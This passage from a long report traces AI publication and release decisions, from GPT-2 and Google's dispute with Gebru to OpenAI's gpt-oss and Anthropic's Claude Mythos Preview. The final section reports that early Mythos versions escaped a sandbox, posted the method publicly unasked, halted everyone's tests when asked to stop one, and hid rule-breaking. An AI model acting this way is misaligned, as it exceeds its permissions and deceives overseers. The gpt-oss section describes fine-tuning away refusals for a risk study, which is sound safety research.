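In 2024 Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back on the decision in an essay that Willison quotes. He thought that if people understand a technology well, the harms they forecast do eventually arrive, but that "we have a poor record" of predicting when they will arrive and how widespread and severe they will be. He saw this as a serious problem for anyone using such forecasts to justify current policy, and warned that governments rarely give back powers. He still supported OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor the spread and effects of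 AI.

A nine-month delay is especially hard to justify if the forecast behind it gets the timing wrong. Holding back GPT-2 could prevent harm only if someone would otherwise have misused it in that period, or if defenders used the time to prepare for what came later. A correct prediction that machines would eventually flood the internet with convincing text did not by itself justify withholding this model in 2019.

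OpenAI revisited its handling of GPT-2 in a March 2025 post about its approach to safety. The company said it had once expected AI to reach human-level ability in a sudden leap, and that the only way to prepare for one was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress, and preferred to release systems, learn from how people used them, and improve the safeguards.

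Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared what it learned at each step, just as it now said it wanted to do, and denied that any of the caution had rested on expecting a sudden leap.

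The events of 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI released the model in steps and published its findings, although it had not announced that plan in February. Cameron's recollections partly support the idea that GPT-2 was practice for later systems. But Cameron expected progress to be fast and to keep accelerating, which is a reason to practise even if no sudden leap comes. OpenAI could fairly say that the feared misuse had not appeared by November 2019. The delay cannot explain why GPT-2 did so little known damage afterwards, when anyone could download it.

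Brundage was more concerned about what the company might do next. He thought the new account treated worries as alarmist and would require "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acted on them. OpenAI had no such evidence in February 2019, when it withheld GPT-2 and said it was not sure this was the right decision. It released the full model nine months later, after looking for misuse and finding little.

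## Review of AI papers before publication, and Google's dispute of 2020

After the argument over GPT-2, AI researchers still had no agreed rules for deciding what to publish. Over the next two years, a non-profit group and one of the field's largest conferences tried to provide some. Meanwhile, Google was reviewing its employees' papers, and in late 2020 it told several employees to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models.

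### What researchers said they wanted

In September and October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, a team of social scientists sent a questionnaire to 3,030 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of it. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report that 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review (20% strongly and 39% somewhat).

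The questionnaire defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of holding serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. A researcher could support such review and still expect to publish everything. Respondents who already knew about AI safety, or wanted the field to prioritize it more, were more likely to support pre-publication review.

The survey also asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. While 84% of respondents said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. On average, respondents thought researchers should be encouraged but not obliged to share code, data and models, a view compatible with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Academics and company researchers gave similar answers.

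### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, spent two years discussing publication with researchers. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations, two each for researchers, laboratory heads, and conferences and journals.

The Partnership on AI recommended that researchers say in each paper what was new, what the work was for, what harm might follow, and how much computing it had taken. The computing figure helps readers estimate what a criminal would have to spend to copy the model. The Partnership asked researchers to concentrate on what their own paper added. A paper describing a small improvement in face recognition might only need to cite earlier work on surveillance, while a major advance called for a fuller discussion. The Partnership also wanted researchers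 to discuss these consequences routinely, in seminars and with colleagues from other fields.

Laboratory heads should raise these questions while a team can still change its plans, and should praise people who point out risks. After the influenza dispute, the American biosecurity board also concluded that reviewing a finished manuscript is too late.

The Partnership proposed that conferences and journals separate two judgements. Ordinary reviewers would assess how well authors had considered consequences, much as they assess authors' knowledge of earlier literature. A separate panel with a wider range of expertise would decide whether a paper was too dangerous to publish in full. The panel could also suggest cutting details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to approved people. The Partnership warned against judging a paper's danger only by what its authors admit, because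 authors will leave out the risks if they expect that describing them frankly will get their paper rejected.

It described other ways the scheme could fail. Researchers might treat it as paperwork, or a list of possible misuses might prompt someone to try them. Companies might write about minor risks to draw attention away from those in their main business. The recommendations were voluntary, and companies rarely published details of their internal reviews, so it is hard to tell how much difference the recommendations made.

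### Impact statements and ethics review at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both good and bad. Under the call for papers, quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, the conference might also reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality.

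*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 published papers and found that most were short, with an average length of 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, as the rules allowed, often by stating that the requirement did not apply to them. The share was 25% among theoretical papers. Statements used positive words more often than negative ones, though word counts are a crude measure of candour. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail.

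Authors had few reasons to put more effort into their broader impact statements. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted a paper that year. Of those who had, the great majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than three-quarters believed that reviewers had ignored it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels", while others said the exercise had made them think. The online survey's sample was small and self-selected, but the short statements were consistent with the responses.

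The conference also set up an ethics review. In 2020 it covered only the thirteen papers that technical reviewers liked but had flagged for an ethical concern. The organisers rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset, according to their summary in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). The blog's author, a computer scientist, could not tell what criteria they had used to reject papers.

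In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which included an item on whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. It also extended ethics review to every flagged paper, whatever its technical merit, and described the review's aim as educational. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers rejected one on ethical grounds and attached conditions to eight others, and they eventually accepted all eight.

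*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 for ethics review and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 882), so the flags were not purely random, but whether a paper got an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. Late in the process the organisers searched the submissions by keyword and found more papers that reviewers should have flagged, including some on surveillance and on generating faces or voices.

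In 2022 the ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31 papers, four of them severe enough for the chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance (NeurIPS, 2022). The checklist remains compulsory. Under the NeurIPS handbook (2026), authors should also release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, and follow responsible-disclosure procedures when a paper exposes a security flaw. Authors may discuss harm anywhere in the paper, but that discussion now counts towards the page limit. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises long checklists for teaching researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy.

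*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined whether ethics concerns raised in review lead to changes in the research. It studied ICLR, another large conference, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. The study found 446 papers that reviewers had flagged for ethics and that later appeared elsewhere after being rejected or withdrawn. In 217 of them, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76, or 17%, showed a change in the methods or in procedures such as consent and data access.

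That figure probably understates the effect of review somewhat. Some of the flags must have been mistaken, as many were at NeurIPS in 2021, and the count leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. But Nishi and colleagues read 25 review histories closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection.

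A conference has limited power to keep research secret. It can refuse to present a paper, but the authors can post it online the same day. A company that employs the authors can also forbid them to post it.

### The paper on large language models

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. She was known for a study showing that face-recognition systems made more mistakes on women and people with darker skin. She and several Google colleagues wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington.

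Bender showed a draft to journalists, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised its argument. According to the draft, training large models uses a lot of electricity and money, so wealthy organisations benefit while poorer communities are harmed more by climate change. The models learn from so much text that nobody can check it properly for racist or abusive language. Companies' work on systems that manipulate words convincingly takes effort away from research into systems that might understand them. Because the output reads well, people can use it to deceive others, or may trust it when it is wrong.

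Google had invented the design behind these models, and one of them, BERT, helped run its search engine.

### What happened between Gebru and Google

Gebru later wrote that she had told Google's policy and public-relations staff about the paper before starting it, and sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes her email and the company's reply. In the reply, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had shared the paper for internal review only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks. It received approval anyway, and they submitted it.

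In November, about a week before Gebru's holiday, her manager's manager told her at a meeting to retract the paper by the 27th. Information Age reported colleagues' account that the authors could instead remove their names. Gebru asked who had objected and why. She was eventually told that her manager could read her a confidential document of criticisms, but that she could not know who had written it. She sent a detailed response and, she said, was again told to retract the paper.

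Vice reported that she then offered to remove her name if Google met certain conditions, including openness about how it had reviewed the paper. Dean said she had asked for the names of everyone he and another executive had consulted, and for their exact comments. If Google refused, she wanted to agree on a leaving date after her holiday. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, describing how Google had handled the paper and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference.

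On 2 December Gebru announced that Google had forced her out. In an email quoted by NDTV, the company had told her that it was accepting her resignation immediately because parts of her message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Dean wrote to staff the next day.

Google and Timnit Gebru agree that the company asked for a paper she co-wrote to be withdrawn and that this led to her departure, as Fortune (2020) reported. They also agree that she set conditions and Google rejected them, but they disagree about most other details of the dispute.

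| Point in dispute | Google's account | The authors' and colleagues' account |
|---|---|---|
| How Gebru's job ended | She resigned | Google fired her while she was still trying to negotiate |
| Whether the authors followed the rules | They gave one day's notice instead of two weeks | Policy staff had known about the paper for at least two months, and Google had approved it |
| Whether the review was normal | It was the regular process, which often leads to changes | Executives ordered a retraction on the basis of anonymous criticism, without discussion |
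| Whether the paper was good enough | It ignored newer work on saving energy and reducing bias | It had 128 references, and the authors were willing to add more |

Gebru had offered to leave at a later date, on terms still to be agreed. Google chose the date itself and cited an email she had written as the reason, which looks more like a dismissal than an accepted resignation.

Dean may have been right that the draft said too little about recent progress. It mentioned several attempts to make models smaller and cheaper, but argued that they were not enough. But authors can usually fix an incomplete literature review in an afternoon or two, and the conference's reviewers had not yet judged the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and "never for the quality of the literature review". He could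 speak only for his own papers, but his comment makes it harder to accept that Google was following its regular process.

More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest. Some outside scientists refused to review papers from Google, according to VentureBeat (2020). The paper appeared at the conference in March 2021, so its argument still reached the public, and the dispute almost certainly brought it more readers.

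### "Sensitive topics"

Three weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that Google had added a further stage of review that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public-relations staff before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race or gender. According to Reuters, the list of sensitive topics also included China, the oil industry, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. Reuters found at least three cases in which the company had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

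A senior manager used the phrase in the headline while reviewing a paper on recommendation systems shortly before publication. The manager added that this did not mean hiding from real challenges. Seemingly harmless projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues", according to an internal page quoted by the reporters, Dave and Dastin. Google declined to comment.

The internal page listed harm to the public and harm to the company together. Reviewers checking for misuse consider what an outsider could do with a result, and the paper by Gebru and her colleagues contained no model, code or new technique that a criminal could use. If its argument was sound, the people most likely to act on it were customers, regulators and other researchers, who might have demanded safer models or bought fewer of them. Delaying publication could not give defenders time to prepare, because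 the paper was itself a warning to them.

The reviewers' interests also differed from those in the influenza case. Michael Osterholm had complained that the biosecurity board heard mainly from scientists whose own work would suffer if it restricted publication. At Google, the people deciding whether to publish worked for a company that stood to lose if the paper was right. They may still have thought the paper was poor, but nobody without that interest had a say in the decision.

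Google changed its procedures in early 2021. Research managers told staff that reviews would become more consistent and that a questionnaire would help teams identify risky projects, according to a later Reuters report. In the same month, the company fired Margaret Mitchell, the ethics team's other leader, for what it called breaches of its security rules.

### Newer complaints at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

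Google merged its main AI research group with DeepMind in 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made approval harder to get. One employee said the lab had stopped a study that made Google's Gemini model look worse than OpenAI's GPT-4, and had also stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of seeming to attack a rival. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws and said it published them after giving the maker time to respond.

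The six-month delay resembles the fixed timetables that Ovadya and Whittlestone had proposed for research that could be misused. But the researchers who spoke to the newspaper thought it was meant to keep competitors from using Google's ideas, which would make it ordinary trade secrecy. The reported decision about Gemini is more like the dispute of 2020, because it would have denied people evidence about a product they were using.

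In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research suggesting that AI might damage the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues that the team faced a tension between careful analysis and advocacy for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. The company said it had expanded its economic research since hiring a chief economist.

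Most of the evidence in both reports comes from unnamed or departing employees, who may have seen only part of the decision. A company can also mislead readers by publishing selectively, even if nothing it publishes is false. Suppose a company completes ten sound studies of its product's effect on jobs, and five find harm. If it publishes all five favourable studies and one of the others, readers will see favourable results in five studies out of six.

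### Telling safety review from commercial review

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, described the "pretext problem" in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. She worried that a laboratory might exaggerate a danger to justify keeping something for its own benefit. She proposed that laboratories say what a system can do and why they are withholding part of it, so that others can judge whether the danger is credible and criticise bad excuses. Critics could do this with GPT-2 because they had a small version of the model and a list of the misuses OpenAI feared. The proposal doesn't help when outsiders don't know that a paper exists. They learned about Google's decision because the authors objected, and Bender could speak freely because she had a tenured university post.

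When a decision to withhold material becomes public, it helps to ask what a malicious reader could have done with that material. The finding that a dataset is too large to check would not help anyone commit fraud. A method for making a chatbot ignore its safeguards is a harder case, because publishing it would both help attackers and embarrass the chatbot's maker. Whom the company told can then indicate its motive, since a company that feared misuse had good reason to share the method privately with people who could fix the weakness, while one that feared bad publicity had good reason to tell nobody.

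The length of a delay is another clue to its motive. Security researchers base theirs on how long a repair should take, whereas a standard wait for everything of strategic value fits a competitive motive better. This test can mislead because a delay that keeps a technique from a rival also keeps it from criminals, and a company may want both.

Written reasons and a right of reply make it harder, though not impossible, to present a commercial objection as a scientific one. In 1981 the cryptographers who agreed to voluntary review by the NSA were promised reasons, as far as secrecy allowed, and an appeal to a committee that the agency did not control. By Gebru's account, Google offered only to have criticisms read to her from a confidential document, and then ignored her detailed response. The involvement of lawyers or publicists does little to show that an objection is commercial, since a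 lawyer may be the first to notice that a dataset violates people's privacy.

The Partnership on AI suggested that authors disclose any changes their employer had made to a paper, but admitted that it did not know how anyone would enforce this. Such a rule would have revealed Google's request for a positive tone, but it would miss papers that a company stopped entirely or that its researchers decided not to write. Outsiders could look for those gaps by comparing a company's published findings about its products with independent studies of the same questions. But often only the company has the data on some of the most important questions, such as how people use a chatbot at work.

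## OpenAI's decision to publish model weights, 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It also published much of its evidence about the models, including a study of how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one, whereas Google had kept its objections to Gebru's paper confidential.

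### Why open weights are the hardest case

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, describes three ways to keep malicious users from doing great harm with a highly capable model. The company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, even from people who try to trick it. It can also watch for misuse and stop it in time, or give access only to people it trusts.

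Refusal training, monitoring and access limits don't work well once a model's weights are public. Users can train the refusals away, the developer can't see what people do on their own computers, and anyone can download a copy. The developer also can't recall the weights, so it has to rely mainly on the model not being capable enough to cause severe harm.

Publishing weights also has benefits that hosted access can't fully provide. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can examine and adapt it. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single specialised processor, and the smaller one on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) suggests that open models could be especially useful for health care where money is short or privacy matters.

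On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. A week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not retrieve them all. One person with a copy had been enough to undo the restriction, as in the unilateralist's curse. Ten days after the leak, Stanford University researchers reported that they had spent less than $600 to turn the smallest version into a model that followed instructions. In July Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2.

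### From the announcement to the release

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public models on many tests. At the end of the month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Reddit users that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. On 31 March he announced that OpenAI would publish an open model in the coming months. He promised to test it under the Preparedness Framework and to do extra work because people would modify it after release.

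Altman then postponed the release twice. On 10 June he said it would come later in the summer, because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time. On 11 July, the week before the new launch date, he said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The company published both models on 5 August.

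The June delay was for product development, so only the July delay counts as publication restraint. The safety study OpenAI published with the models makes Altman's explanation for the July delay believable, though the company did not say which tests it ran in those 25 days.

### Who decides at OpenAI

The framework covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. For each, it defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical, that call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, for example by helping someone with only basic training make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before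 it releases a High model, and already during development for a Critical one.

OpenAI staff first run automated tests on a model and compile the results in a report. If the model crosses a threshold, they write a second report on its safeguards. Publishing weights can require a new review even for a model they have already assessed, and the testers should then retrain the model as an attacker might.

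The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more evidence. It also recommends whether to release the model and with what safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision. A committee of the board of directors can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

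The advisory group has little power of its own. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final group decisions. Leadership can also act without the group, since OpenAI specifies that it cannot "filibuster". The influenza board of 2012 was advisory too, but its members came from outside the government, and it recorded the minority's reasons alongside the majority's. OpenAI's group must explain its recommendations to leadership, but the framework does not require it to pass on a losing member's objections.

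Any employee may raise concerns about how OpenAI applies the framework and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI can limit what it shares. The company promises to investigate possible violations. This promise helps an employee who thinks someone skipped a required test more than one who thinks the group followed the rules but misjudged the evidence. For gpt-oss, OpenAI published the group's conclusion but no vote or objections, so outsiders don't know whether any member disagreed.

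OpenAI wrote a second policy in 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, as well as harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. If the justification fails for an open-weight model, the company can do little more than warn people.

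In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Unreleased OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face, and the company had paused some training over the hacking ability of its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new version would combine its safeguards across training and release. Its 1 September announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 revision.

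The staff who prepare the evidence may also have changed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks at the end of July 2026 and divided its work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team but confirmed that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all report to its head of safety. The two accounts describe much the same arrangement. Specialists may judge their own subjects better this way, but someone still has to notice dangers that span subjects.

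### The worst-case study

Developers had usually assessed the harm an open-weight model might do by measuring how often the released version refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI objected that a determined attacker would modify the model first. They therefore made versions of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused requests, and trained them to be as capable as possible in either biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the modified versions.

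The researchers compared the altered versions of gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the High threshold. If an altered gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was probably below the threshold too. They also compared the altered versions with DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, which are open-weight models from Chinese companies. This second comparison showed how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download.

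In biology, the altered model was good at answering written questions but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than R1. For one new test, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory that were not available online, then introduced errors. Twelve other experts with doctorates took the test, and OpenAI set the standard at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, which no model reached.

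OpenAI had also tried to limit what the model learned about biology by filtering out hazardous material and roughly halving its use of several biological datasets. To test whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without it. The two models did about equally well in biology. Evo 2's developers had achieved a clearer effect by leaving whole classes of virus out of the training data.

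Extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and left it below o3. No model could complete an attack unaided in any of five simulated computer networks. The model usually failed because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or abandoned a promising approach, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge.

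An attacker can also keep trying. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Somebody searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying that often in a live network would probably be noticed.

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed this evidence and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High threshold in either field. It mostly scored no higher than o3 and did not meet OpenAI's standard for correcting laboratory procedures. It also could not read images, which limited its use in laboratory work that depends on seeing results.

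The comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below the threshold. The margin in biology was also fairly small. In July 2025, three months after releasing o3, the company began treating another product, ChatGPT agent, as having High biological capability.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed some of what the model could do, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities. The company can test a hosted model again when better techniques appear, and add safeguards if necessary. People who downloaded gpt-oss can apply the same techniques to their copies indefinitely.

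### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI-testing organisation METR and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist, to review the study's methods. The reviewers received an early draft and some unpublished details, and could question the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as highly urgent. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22, including nine of the urgent ones.

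Several of these changes made the tests harder to dismiss. The researchers trained the model on more examples of faulty laboratory procedures, added the test based on unpublished procedures, and updated an old virology test. They also explained more clearly what resources they assumed an attacker would have and how they set the human scores.

OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting the other three urgent recommendations. One was to give the model several attempts in every test and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain. Another was to stop using a test of published laboratory procedures to decide whether a model was High, because the test was not realistic enough. OpenAI agreed that the test was imperfect but thought that dropping it would leave a major gap.

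The third was to measure what an attacker could achieve with a closed model and an open one together, using the open model whenever the closed one refused. An attacker who already uses a closed chatbot might want gpt-oss for this purpose. OpenAI replied that its closed models seldom refused the test questions, so the measurement would reveal little. That is a fair objection to using those questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, but it does not answer the reviewers' question, which would need tests that closed models do refuse.

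OpenAI did not describe the eight less urgent recommendations it left out. It had also asked the reviewers to assess the method, and they had no power to stop the release. Still, outsiders can see what the reviewers requested and judge some of OpenAI's replies.

### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss would add little danger because similar models were already public. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. On most of the biology tests, OpenAI found that at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss. If anything, the comparison overstated the added risk, because the researchers had not given the other models the same extra training.

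The argument for publishing the weights works when attackers can already get an equally useful model and withholding the new one would not slow them down. Test scores alone do not establish this. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and needs a cluster of expensive processors, whereas gpt-oss-120b runs on one. Many more people can therefore run one model than another with the same score. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had counted only test scores and that ease of use might also matter.

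The argument also depends on when someone makes it. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally better. Moonshot published Kimi K2 on 11 July, the day Altman announced the second delay, and Alibaba published Qwen 3 Thinking two weeks later. OpenAI added both to its comparison and found that they had largely caught up with the altered gpt-oss. OpenAI was right to include them, since the comparison should be with what people could download on the day of release. But the same model would have looked like a larger step in mid-July than in August. OpenAI's case for publishing the full GPT-2 had grown stronger in the same way.

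Small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one. Suppose that public models score 40 on a test of dangerous knowledge, that serious danger begins at 70, and that everyone regards a gain of less than five points as insignificant. If each new release scores four points more than the last, the eighth will reach 72, even though each developer could truthfully say it had added little. Wallace and colleagues warned about such a series and recommended considering a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

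OpenAI's High threshold for biology measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, so newer open models do not raise the baseline as long as the threshold stays fixed. Because gpt-oss was below that threshold, the decision to release it did not depend on marginal risk alone.

However, the framework lets OpenAI relax its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

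OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision containing this clause as strengthening its requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision divided experts, and that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one. The company had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". The clause reflects the fact that one company's safeguards accomplish less when people can get the same help elsewhere. But if two companies both have such a clause, each can cite the other's relaxed safeguards as a reason to relax its own, as long as it stays slightly stricter. With open weights, staying slightly stricter makes little difference, because users can train away both models' refusals.

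### Open weights in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, although Google publishes those of its smaller Gemma models. Meta, once the best-known American supporter of open weights, said in July 2025 that it would have to be careful about which models it published. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies.

OpenAI has not ruled out further open releases. It promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to consider a model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards. But *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, includes blocking and monitoring among the company's main protections, and the company cannot apply either to copies that people run themselves.

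Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. They called for ways to make models harder to retrain for harmful purposes, and for more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks. If the four-month average gap that Epoch AI found between open and closed models holds for hacking, then in early 2027 someone could publish a model with abilities like those OpenAI found in Astra, which may leave defenders little time to prepare.

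## Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, which agreed to use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic withheld the model from the public even though it concluded, under its own policy, that the risk of catastrophe was low. OpenAI had published gpt-oss after reaching a similar conclusion, that the model was below the danger thresholds in OpenAI's policy.

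### From training to restricted access

Anthropic recounted the decision in its *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tested abilities, behaviour and safeguards. Early in training, staff saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. With earlier models, employees could start using a new version as soon as it passed the tests run during training. This time Anthropic first held a 24-hour review because it worried that a model with aims of its own might do damage inside the company's systems.

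During the review, only a small group could use the model, and nobody could run it in tools that let it act on a computer by itself. Specialists in security, model behaviour and the model's internal workings ran about a dozen checks in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of employees' real coding requests and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no evidence that it was consistently pursuing unwanted goals. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

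The review missed the model's worst behaviour. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions. In one test, an automated tester posing as a user told the model to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message to a researcher. The model did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Another time, an employee asked the model to stop one test running on a server, and it stopped everyone's tests. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them.

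Testers have little chance of catching rare behaviour in a day. Early versions of the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. If the rate had been exactly one in 100,000, testers who examined 10,000 interactions would have had about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case (1 − 0.99999^10,000), and would have needed about 300,000 for a 95% chance. Anthropic also admitted that the review had not tested the model enough in long sessions of independent work, which worried it most. It still thought the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals beforehand.

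Testers found that the model was very good at hacking, and Anthropic decided to reserve it for defenders. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, an essay criticising the company's timing, quotes the announcement, which named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic monitored them for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers. Unlike coordinated disclosure, which gives a software maker time to fix one flaw, this arrangement gave defenders time with a tool that could find many.

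In its account of the decision, Anthropic does not say who made it or whether anybody objected.

### What the model could do

Mythos Preview found flaws that software makers did not know about, including some in major operating systems and web browsers, and worked out how to exploit them with little human guidance. Anthropic and outside testers also compared it with earlier models.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Earlier models |
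|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software from a description (1,507 tasks, one attempt each) | 83% | Claude Opus 4.6: 67%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65% |
| Taking control of part of the Firefox 147 browser, starting from known crashes | Used four separate flaws | Opus 4.6: one flaw, unreliably |
| Breaking into a simulated company network, a task of more than ten hours for an expert | Completed | No other leading model had completed it |

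The model also solved all 35 hacking puzzles in another test on each of ten attempts, so Anthropic no longer considers that test informative.

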